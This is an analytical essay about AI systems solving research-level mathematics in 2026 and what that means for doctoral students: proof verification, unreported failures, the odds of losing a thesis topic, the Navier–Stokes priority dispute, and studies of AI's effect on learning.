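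When a result has a Lean proof, people still need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed this for OpenAI's formal statements as of 10 October. The check is small for the result on zeros of the zeta function. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function. Problems that need new definitions require more careful checking. In May Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, and Quanta Magazine describes those versions as riddled with errors.

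Formalisation is getting faster, though. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and in November the company said the same job now takes 30 hours. If that continues, the backlog of unchecked results should shrink quickly, so errors look like the most temporary gap in the evidence.

### What a student can buy

One of OpenAI's August results concerns games for two players who can't talk to each other. Suppose they can win a certain game at most 90% of the time. If they play 50 copies at once and treat each one separately, they will win all 50 at most about 0.5% of the time, but they might do better by coordinating their answers across the copies. The open question was how quickly the chance of winning every copy must shrink as copies are added when the players share quantum entanglement. Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on this problem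 as a graduate student, and the resulting work is among his proudest. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) says GPT-5.5 had made little progress on the problem a month before OpenAI's unreleased model solved it with a proof that builds on his own paper.

A student who tried the best publicly available model on the problem in July would have concluded that AI would not solve it soon, and would have been proved wrong within weeks.

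Students also have far less money than the companies. The extreme case is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, puts the computing bill at the equivalent of about $15 million, and no department has that much to spend on a thesis. OpenAI said that 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, according to a headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is about a century of work for one agent.

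The October results took far fewer resources to produce. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to a single agent. That suggests expert prompting matters less than it did when O'Donnell gave the model a hint about Conitzer's problem, at least for results of ordinary size. The largest result, the zero-free strip for the zeta function, is an exception. It didn't come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more computing than the rest. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results, so outsiders can't check how simple the others were.

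Access does improve quickly. The August results came from an internal version of Astra, and by early October anyone could pay to use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has also promised 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. So a company's lead over a well-equipped student has lately been about two months, and its remaining advantage is mostly that it can spend a great deal on one problem.

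Companies also have information that is harder to buy. After OpenAI announced its ten solutions, people gave some of the same problems to other models, and some of those models solved them without being told how. Mowshowitz concludes that existing models could already have found many of the proofs if someone had asked. But the people who asked knew which problems to try, because OpenAI had already tried a long list and discarded the failures. A student with one thesis problem doesn't have that information, and can't tell whether a model's failure means that the problem is hard or that the next attempt would have worked.

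### Answering questions and choosing them

In the post about Nathanson's sumset questions, Gowers drew a distinction that might limit how far his experience applies to other fields. People in combinatorics tend to start from a question and work backwards, looking for something that would be enough to answer it. In other parts of mathematics, people more often work forwards from ideas and then have to judge which of their results are interesting.

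Here is an example of working forwards. Every whole number above 1 breaks up into primes in exactly one way. If you allow numbers such as 1 + √−5 as well, this stops being true:

6 = 2 × 3
6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

A laptop can check the arithmetic instantly, and none of those four factors breaks down any further. The two lines don't answer a question that anybody would put on a list of open problems. Somebody had to decide that the failure deserved a theory, and no program can check whether an observation like this is worth ten years of someone's time. Several people in the nineteenth century decided that it was, and their theory is part of the background to the number systems that OpenAI's model used in May to disprove Erdős's unit-distance conjecture.

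The evidence doesn't support the simple worry that AI is good at combinatorics and weak elsewhere. Fortnow's catalogue of the October release lists 37 groups of results in combinatorics and 40 in theoretical computer science, which often uses similar methods. Together they make up only 21% of the 372. The catalogue can't show where the success rate is highest, since that depends on how many problems the model tried in each field. But the Riemann hypothesis is number theory and the complex structure on the six-sphere is geometry, so neither is the kind of puzzle about finite sets to which people said AI would be confined.

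In all these results, a person had already written down the question. Lists of open problems contain only stated questions, and the blind tests start from a finished statement with a known proof. The ranking of the hundred most-discussed problems has the same slant, since a good definition wouldn't appear on it.

The models do invent things on the way to an answer. Moshkovitz had never seen anything like the code in the Unique Games proof, and Claude proposed the long chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof. Either might have grown into a small research programme if a person had thought of it first. In each case, though, the model had a target against which to check whether the invention worked. Nobody has yet published a test in which a model receives a field instead of a question and proposes definitions and problems that other mathematicians find worth taking up. Such a test would probably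 be slow, since mathematicians can take decades to judge a definition.

This gap is narrower than it sounds, because building a new theory also requires proving dozens of lemmas. Once a lemma is written down, it is the kind of problem the blind tests cover.

### A proof that nobody has absorbed

When Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, the number theorist Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Calegari disagrees on Persiflage, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad has in mind the days when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case.

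Calegari borrows a comparison from the mathematician Daniel Litt to the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. In his version, Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. A reader objected that this made Alpöge sound like a bystander. Calegari agreed and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement, but he kept his conclusion, "Now the work on RH can begin."

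Another reader pointed out that mathematicians have relied for years on the classification of finite simple groups, though no single person understands all of it. This is only a partial precedent for the Riemann proof, much of which no person has ever thought through. People wrote the tens of thousands of pages in the classification proof, and presumably each page made sense to somebody at the time.

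A closer precedent may be Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes, as 11 is 3 + 3 + 5. Helfgott believed he had fixed the problems in the first version, but the argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal version settled the matter only this November. For more than a decade, one person understood the proof but the rest of the field couldn't be quite sure of it, whereas everyone can be sure of the Riemann proof although nobody understands it.

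How much this matters depends on what you want a proof for. Hundreds of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold whether or not anyone understands the proof. That is a large gain. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods. People reused the unit-distance construction within a week because they could follow it, and nobody can do the same with the Riemann proof. The shorter Lean proof and Rubinstein's guide are attempts to make it easier to follow, but it's too early to know how much they will help.

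OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this criticism. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company gave its three late-October results to expert "shepherds" who would complete the work. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI also offered to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI. The independent advisory group it consulted about the October release called that release "the beginning, not the completion" of human understanding, and added that mathematical research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs" (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). It is unclear whether there are enough shepherds. They can manage three results but not 372 in a day, and a manuscript that no specialist picks up may sit unread even if it is correct.

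### Who reports the results

Most of the evidence comes from two companies that sell the models. Lozano-Robledo, a number theorist, pointed out in early October that Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing in November and OpenAI in early 2027. He argued that both gain if the public believes their systems can solve any mathematical problem, and that they never discuss how much computing they use on famous problems without solving them. OpenAI had disclosed its 4,000 attempts two days before his post, which partly answers the last point, but it did not give the cost of the failures.

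The independent sources also have ties to the companies. The June blind test received money from philanthropic foundations and unrestricted donations from major AI companies, including Anthropic, which didn't enter a model that time. OpenAI helped assemble the advisory group whose guidelines it followed in October. But the group also asked AI developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI publicly refused, saying it needs such tests to develop its tools. The group also stressed that its advice was not an endorsement of the results.

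Sceptics have something at stake as well. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which warned that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of research. They may well be right, but their own standing rests on solving problems. Lozano-Robledo acknowledges his stake by telling readers that he writes as a tenured professor.

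Weil's claim about the Erdős problems was quickly shown to be wrong, partly because Bloom knew the literature and partly because researchers at rival companies were happy to point out the mistake. A company also can't get a false proof past the Lean kernel. But it can choose which problems to try, which results to release and when, so its interests affect the evidence mainly through what it leaves out.

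### Which gaps could sink the claim?

Two of these problems could make it false that AI solves research-level mathematics: the models could be finding only old proofs, or their new proofs could be wrong. Both have happened, and both could still overturn individual results, most likely minor ones without a Lean proof. But the claim as a whole would fail only if the October blind test had gone wrong for nearly every problem, even though its answers were unpublished, and several independent checking programs had made the same mistake about the Riemann hypothesis, and that is no longer a serious possibility.

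The other gaps affect how widely the claim applies. Unreported failures and unequal budgets affect how often a model will succeed and for whom, and the companies' interests are a reason to assume that the true success rate is lower than the announcements suggest. These gaps matter most to a student, because the headline results give almost no information about how a model would do on a typical thesis problem tried by a typical person. Better reporting wouldn't close the gap over choosing questions. Nobody has measured that part of research, and a model could keep improving on all the current tests without anyone learning whether it can do it.

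Whether AI has solved the Riemann hypothesis depends on whether solving a problem includes understanding the result. AI has established that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians only partly know why, and people will probably be working on that for years.

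## How likely is it that a thesis problem will be solved by AI first?

A PhD thesis has to contain something new, so a student can lose years of work if somebody else publishes the result first. Students worried about being scooped like this long before AI. In his May post about Nathanson's sumset questions, Gowers argued that AI has also raised the minimum standard for a beginner's result. It used to be enough to solve an open problem that at least one person found interesting, but now the result also has to be one that language models can't prove. That rules out most of the easier problems that supervisors used to give students first.

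Gowers added that students can use language models too, so their task is to prove something with a model's help that the model couldn't have proved alone. By May he had done a lot of such joint work, and the models had made useful contributions but had no game-changing ideas, which left plenty for the person to do. Most of the results OpenAI released five months later came from a single prompt each, and it's hard to see what a beginner would have added.

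A problem that AI can't solve may also be too hard for a student. In a February post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow considered a future in which AI is so good at proving theorems that if it can't settle a conjecture, "you might as well not try." He offered this as one extreme, the other being that AI never has new ideas. If the first is even partly right, a student needs a problem that is too hard for a model alone but within reach of the two together, and nobody knows how many such problems exist.

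### One list, before and after AI

Thomas Bloom's website of questions posed by Paul Erdős is the best place to measure how fast problems are being solved. Bloom started it in early 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, and it had nearly 1,000 by August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or about five and a half a month. Some of those solutions were years old and had only just come to light. At the start of August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. At the 2024–25 pace, solving the open ones would have taken almost ten years.

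Three attempts on the list during 2026 suggest a very different pace:

| When | Who tried | Problems | New solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A Google DeepMind team, with Gemini | 700 | 4, plus forgotten solutions to 9 more |
| May | Another DeepMind team, with an agent | 353 | 9 |
| August to October | Anybody, with or without AI | 68 of the hardest | 17 |

The share solved rose from 0.6% to 2.5% to 25%. The last row counts everyone's attempts and spending, so the increase doesn't mean that one system got forty times better. But a student working on an Erdős problem is competing with everyone, so the last row is the relevant one.

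Amateurs could also solve a thesis problem first. Until May, Bloom told Quanta Magazine, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using models that anyone could pay for. Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training, used a ChatGPT Pro subscription to solve a problem that had been open for 60 years, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price does by hand what a harness automates, giving each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check until there are no more objections. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, and relies on a friend, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, to find people who can.

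On Christmas morning Barreto announced that the two had solved Problem 333 with AI, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had already settled it in a 1977 paper.

Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore." Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, expected AI to overtake him. He took six months' leave in 2024 to do mathematics while he could still beat it, because he wanted the results to be his.

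Bloom's website probably made all this happen sooner. Erdős scattered his problems across more than 1,000 papers, often in ambiguous wording. Bloom collected them, worked out what each one ought to mean and recorded which were still open. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that the companies then realised they could use the collection as a benchmark. DeepMind's May team narrowed its search further, to problems already written in formal logic. So a question becomes a riskier thesis topic when people state it precisely, list it publicly and translate it into Lean, even though these are otherwise good things to do.

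New mathematics keeps producing new questions, as Fortnow pointed out in the same February post, but the easy ones may not be replaced once they are solved. Mathematicians who used to publish lists of easy questions can now give them to a model first. Any that it answers will become theorems in the paper, leaving only the ones it failed on as open problems. Bloom hoped from the start that his site would end up as a core of interesting, difficult problems. That would be good for mathematics, but beginners need easier problems.

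### The chance of lasting four years

Suppose somebody else has a probability p of solving a student's problem each year. The probability that nobody else solves it is 1 − p over one year and (1 − p)⁴ over four years.

| Yearly chance of losing the problem | Chance that it lasts four years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 54% | 5% |

The 10% row roughly matches the yearly rate at which Erdős problems were solved before AI. The 111 changes in 20 months come to about 67 a year, or a tenth of the 652 problems now open. This is a crude estimate, since the list was shorter then and some of the solutions weren't new.

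The last row gives the rate for famous problems in the second half of 2026, when 32 of the 100 most-discussed were resolved. If 68% of the open problems stay open through each half-year, 46% will still be open after one year and about 5% after four years.

A typical thesis problem differs from both groups. Here p is the chance that somebody gives the question to a strong model during the year, times the chance that the model then answers it. Companies and hobbyists give every new model the famous problems, so the first chance is close to 100% and p depends on whether the model can solve them. For an obscure question, p depends mainly on whether anybody asks. Hardly anybody will, but the model may well succeed if they do.

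If the chance that anybody asks is one in ten each year, and the model would succeed seven times in ten, as GPT-6 Astra did in October's blind test, then p is 7% and the problem has a 75% chance of lasting four years. Now suppose that a company adds the same question to a list of thousands, like the one OpenAI tried before its October release. The chance that somebody asks is suddenly 100%, and if the question really is lemma-sized, the student has a 30% chance of still having it afterwards. (Most of the problems on OpenAI's list were evidently harder than that.)

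The formula also assumes that p stays the same, and it won't. Models are improving, so p could rise. If it started at 10% and doubled every year, the chance of lasting four years would be

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.09

which is 9% instead of 66%.

Surviving serious attempts also lowers p. If half the problems on a list are easy, with a 60% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 5% chance, about 33% of the list will be solved in the first year. About 21% of the remainder will be solved in the second year and 13% of what is left in the third, because the easy problems tend to be solved first. A problem that has survived a year of serious attempts is therefore safer than it first seemed. This holds only if people did attempt it, and a better model can suddenly make a hard problem easy.

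Few students spend four years on a single question, which also lowers the risk. If p, the yearly chance that AI solves a given problem, is 20%, a student who works on one problem for four years has a 41% chance of finishing it before AI does. A student who works on four separate problems for a year each has an 82% chance of finishing at least three of them first. This calculation assumes the four risks are independent, which they may not be. A student whose four problems all came from the same narrow area could lose several at once to a single release like OpenAI's in October.

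### Navier–Stokes

One well-documented case of AI overtaking human work began with a doctoral thesis. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with friction moves, and one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Mathematicians often study these equations alongside the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

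Most recent attempts used computer simulations to look for a blowup. In his 2021 thesis, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct one by hand, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Martínez-Zoroa and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, layer infinitely many well-behaved flows so that together they blow up. The combined flow also needs an outside push, called a force. By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but their force was rough, and the last step was to make it smooth, as the Millennium problem requires.

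Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach, using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Progress was slow for most of a year. By 22 August 2026 they had a Lean proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force and planned to spend some time making it readable.

On 1 September, people at OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company then set agents running a new internal model on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no force. The company then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and on 5 September one group had a proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out three papers just before midnight on 7 September, one of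 which Buckmaster called "AI slop", and OpenAI announced its result the next day.

Both sides agree that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first on the Euler equations with a smooth force, and OpenAI claims priority for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had put into the company's coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It conceded that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this is unlikely.

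Buckmaster also says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge's name off a paper. Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, and has apologised for a remark about ruining a career. No one has independently tested either account, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI's agent logs and the terms of the products the pair used might settle the data question.

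The undisputed leak in this affair was gossip. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has confirmed that the company tried the problem because of rumours about Anthropic. A year's head start shrank to a few days once a company with enough computers heard that the problem might be within reach. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the affair as a question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished work, and a student who pastes thesis drafts into a chatbot should also read the data terms.

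Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa may have lost the most, since both groups took the obvious next step in their programme. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, though he was happy for Buckmaster. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The 2021 thesis is more valuable now, but a student who had started a thesis in 2025 on making the force smooth would have lost the topic within about a year.

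There may be some mathematics left to do after OpenAI's solution. According to Scientific American, OpenAI solved the problem as the prize committee wrote it, but many experts picture a fluid with no outside force, and the method may not extend to that case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's in November.

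Buckmaster (2026) concludes in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* that the race to be first to solve a famous problem is over. He compares OpenAI's system to Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Only IBM could use Deep Blue then, but a phone now plays much better chess. If computing on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort becomes cheap, hobbyists like Price will have it and will quickly run out of famous problems to solve.

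### What the forecasters got wrong

An American student who starts in 2027 needs the value of p for the thesis years, from about 2029 to 2033. Estimating it requires a forecast, and recent forecasts about AI and mathematics have a poor record.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind: perhaps a year and a half until his company solves a Millennium problem | OpenAI announced Navier–Stokes about 20 months later |
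| March 2025 | Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician: 3:1 odds against AI matching the year's best papers by 2030 | By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet |
| July 2025 | Litt: an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is "obviously not" clearly on the horizon | It came 16 months later |
| November 2025 | Median expert on a panel of 339: 60% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | It took ten months |
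| October 2026 | Terence Tao: an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in around 2050 | It came the next month |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters: 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year | The Riemann hypothesis fell on 20 November |

Litt made the bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that builds training environments for AI. The bet required the AI to work by itself and cost no more than human experts. Odds of 3:1 mean that Litt thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt on his change of mind, and Willison (2025) quotes the remark about the Riemann hypothesis.

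Litt's mistakes are more instructive because he is a careful observer. In an interview with Epoch AI, when the models were roughly at the level of contest problems, he said that they were not that good at number theory or algebraic geometry and couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. That was probably a fair account of the models he had used. He correctly expected them to settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and thought about for a few hours, but he was wrong about how much further they would go and how soon.

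The panel's forecast was better than it looks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) gives the 60% figure for 2040. For 2030, the median was only about 20%, among both experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). But a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he put 2027 at 2% mainly because of this rule. He put 2030 at 40%, twice the median, largely because he took Hassabis's remark seriously. Under the rule, nobody on the panel has been wrong yet. That is little comfort to a student, who loses a thesis topic on the day the proof appears.

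Nearly all these forecasts were too slow, but it would be easy to overcorrect, as prediction markets probably did over P versus NP in the week after the Riemann proof. Forecasts that were too slow also get more attention than those that were too fast, because only a proof makes news. The safer inference is that well-informed people can be wrong by more than twenty years about something a month away. A student should therefore distrust any plan that works only if AI progresses at one particular speed.

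Forecasters also disagree about the coming years as much as ever. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Two weeks later, in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil told Patel that his median estimate for full automation was 2040, with about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029.

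If Patel is right, a student who starts in 2027 will have had a topic for about a year when AI catches up with the best mathematicians. If Erdil's median forecast is right, the same student will graduate seven years before full automation. But the risk that AI solves the student's thesis problem first differs less between the two forecasts than these dates suggest, because AI can solve hard problems before it can do everything mathematicians do. It has already solved the Riemann hypothesis and the smooth-force problem, and a typical thesis problem is much easier than either.

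Gowers made the vaguest forecast, and it has held up best. In May he guessed that what it means to do mathematical research "will have changed out of all recognition" by 2029, and added that his comments would probably be out of date within months.

Nobody has measured the yearly risk that AI will solve an ordinary thesis problem first, so any figure is a guess. For a precisely stated question already in print, 20% to 30% a year seems reasonable for 2027, and at that rate AI would more likely than not solve it within four years. For a question known only to a supervisor and a few colleagues, the risk is perhaps 5% to 10% a year, or between one in five and one in three over four years. Both risks will probably be higher by 2029, when a student who starts in 2027 chooses a topic.

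## What is slow, specialised training worth if research can be automated?

A PhD student gives up several years of ordinary pay to learn skills that should make later work more valuable. Economists call these skills human capital, because people invest in them much as a company invests in machines. Suppose a graduate could earn $80,000 a year in a job but takes a $35,000 stipend for six years instead. The lost pay comes to $270,000. If the doctorate raises the graduate's pay for the next 30 years, an extra $9,000 a year covers that, ignoring interest. If AI wipes out the advantage after ten years, the extra has to be $27,000 a year. The figures are invented, but in real cases too, longer training means the skills have to stay scarce for longer to make up for the lost pay.

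### General skills and narrow ones

The economist Gary Becker distinguished general human capital, which is useful to many employers (such as knowing how to program), from specific human capital, which is useful to only one (such as knowing a company's filing system). Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that a firm won't pay to teach general skills, because rivals can hire the people it has trained. Trainees therefore do useful work in exchange for their training. A law firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour while the lawyer learns the trade. Many doctoral students make a similar exchange when they teach undergraduates for a small stipend.

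A mathematician's knowledge is general in Becker's sense even when it is very narrow. An expert on sumsets can take that expertise to any university, though few will want it. But narrow knowledge can lose its value everywhere at once. When AI proved VP ≠ VNP, this happened to anyone who had specialised in slightly better lower bounds for the permanent. The proof didn't reduce the value of their ability to find the wasteful step in a long argument. Most doctorates teach both narrow knowledge and skills like this, and it's hard to acquire the skills without spending years on the narrow knowledge.

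Doctorates are long and narrow partly because of what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, so it has to learn more before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer, learning a smaller part of their subject and working in larger teams. Jones found all three trends among inventors.

A language model trained on most of what mathematicians have published removes part of this burden. ChatGPT extended Rajagopal's paper on sumsets without the weeks of study a student would have needed first. A mathematician who needs a lemma from an unfamiliar field can now ask a model for it, and may never have to learn the field. This lowers the value of just knowing what other people have proved, which used to be a large part of why people consulted experts.

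AI also adds to the burden. OpenAI's October release and the first Riemann proof alone added more pages than anyone could read in ten years. People who want to understand the newest mathematics now have more to learn than in 2025, though those content to use theorems without following the proofs have less. Long training keeps its value to the extent that somebody still needs people who understand the newest mathematics.

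### If proving becomes free

Suppose a mathematician spends 60% of working time proving things and the rest choosing questions, checking and explaining. If AI does all the proving, each result takes the mathematician only 40% as long, so they can produce 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many results per hour. But results that are easier to produce will probably be worth less. An hour of the mathematician's work becomes more valuable only if the value of each result falls by less than 60%, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

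| Fall in the price of a result | What an hour earns, compared with before |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 times as much |
| 30% | 1.75 times as much |
| 60% | The same |
| 80% | Half |
| 90% | A quarter |

If a share s of the work no longer takes the worker any time, output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and hourly earnings rise only if the price per unit of output falls by less than s. If that share is 90%, output per hour rises tenfold, and the price can fall by up to 90% before hourly earnings drop.

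Mathematicians exchange theorems for jobs, grants and reputation, and the number of jobs doesn't grow when applicants prove more. If every applicant has 2.5 times as many papers, each paper counts for 40% of what it did, so each applicant's papers are worth the same in total as before. This is the 60% row of the table. The value of each paper could fall further, because amateurs such as Liam Price can now produce results too, and each new result makes theorems a little less scarce.

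The calculation also treats all the remaining work as equally skilled. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the answer usually depends on how much expertise that work needs. When a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, the rest needs more expertise, and the people who have it earn more. Pay falls when the machine takes over the hard parts, because less expert people can then do the job. Automating the same task can therefore raise pay in an occupation where it was an easy part and lower pay where it was a hard part.

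Proving theorems was always the hard part of a mathematician's job, or at least the part that departments paid for. The systems in the June blind test were weakest at the hardest step of a proof, and tools with that weakness would have made experts more valuable. But the October systems did much better, and AI has since settled questions that no expert could answer. Mathematicians are left with choosing questions, judging answers and explaining them. If these tasks need as much training as proving did, a doctorate can still be worthwhile. Most people who defend slow training argue that they do.

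### Learning to direct a machine

In his May post, Gowers doubts that the pleasure of solving a problem justifies spending several years on it when the answer is already available. His better reason for the training is that solving hard problems gives people insight into how problems get solved, which they don't get from reading other people's solutions. This insight should make them better at solving problems with AI. He compares them to very good programmers, who get more out of AI coding tools than mediocre ones do, and to people with a solid grasp of arithmetic, who notice when a calculator's answer seems wrong.

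Specialised training seems to have helped in several cases from 2026. Rajagopal could ask ChatGPT for small sets that behave like geometric series because he had built the original construction. Conitzer doubts that he would have found his shorter proof without years of work on related problems. Alpöge steered Claude towards the theta lifts.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. They accepted the other answers as they came, or gave up on them. On the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more expertise, so they intervened most where their training mattered. The study comes from OpenAI, though, and it doesn't show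 that following up improved the answers.

AI may take over the directing and the checking as well, which would weaken Gowers's argument. O'Donnell's hint to ChatGPT about Conitzer's problem pointed to one of two likely answers, and a program could have tried both. In October a single prompt to GPT-6 Astra cost about $3.60 per problem, so trying a hundred hints would cost about $360. A good hint is worth no more than the cost of trying all the bad ones, and that cost is falling. It's harder to see how a program would have come up with Rajagopal's question about geometric series, though perhaps another model could have suggested it.

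Automated proof checking is further along. The Lean kernel checks proofs mechanically, without relying on intuition about when an answer is wrong, and AI agents are getting much faster at writing proofs it can check. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, but that takes sound knowledge of the definitions, which a good master's student may have, rather than years of proving new theorems.

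Gowers's claim is probably right about the next year or two. The people who got the most out of AI in 2026 were mostly very good mathematicians already, but they also had better access than everyone else, so their success doesn't prove much by itself. The skill of directing AI is valuable only while a person and a model together do better than the model alone, and nobody knows whether that will still be true when a student who starts in 2027 graduates. Gowers's more modest claim, that research-level mathematics is a highly transferable skill, doesn't depend on this. It would make the training general human capital, useful even to employers with no interest in theorems. That's plausible, but employers have always been able to find clear thinkers who don't have doctorates.

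### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Gowers assumes that people learn less from a solution they have only read. Researchers have begun to test a similar claim, but the experiments below involve schoolchildren and undergraduates, not doctoral students.

The best-known study is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. It covered about fifty ordinary classrooms in the ninth to eleventh grades, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual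 materials, such as the textbook.

| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more than the control group | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

These results come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A class that would solve 40 of 100 practice problems unaided would solve 59 with GPT Base and 91 with GPT Tutor. If that class would have scored 60 on the later test, taken without AI, after practising unaided, it would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base and 60 after practising with GPT Tutor. Neither group's success in practice was a good guide to what it had learned.

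A newer experiment, however, suggests that AI can help people learn. The July version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes supervised sessions in which undergraduates read about an unfamiliar subject and wrote an analytical essay, with or without AI. They then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. In the March draft, students who had used AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there after a week. One reason was that they spent less time writing and more time looking things up.

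The experiments probably had different results because AI replaced different parts of the work. In Turkey, it could do the exercises that were supposed to teach the method. In the undergraduate study, it took over some of the writing, which the test didn't measure. If so, the effect on learning depends on whether AI does the part of the work the student was meant to learn from, which in a mathematics doctorate is finding proofs.

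Reviews of the wider research give this limited support. From a pool of 1,686 papers, the November edition of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) found 52 on AI in schools that can separate cause from effect, up from 20 in the March edition. The researchers warn against generalising from them to all American schools. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently (Schwartz, 2026, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Education Week). The March edition (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found clear gains while students had AI and mixed results once researchers took it away. Many of the experiments were very short, some as short as a single 20-minute session.

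The more positive summaries deserve less trust. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) about AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

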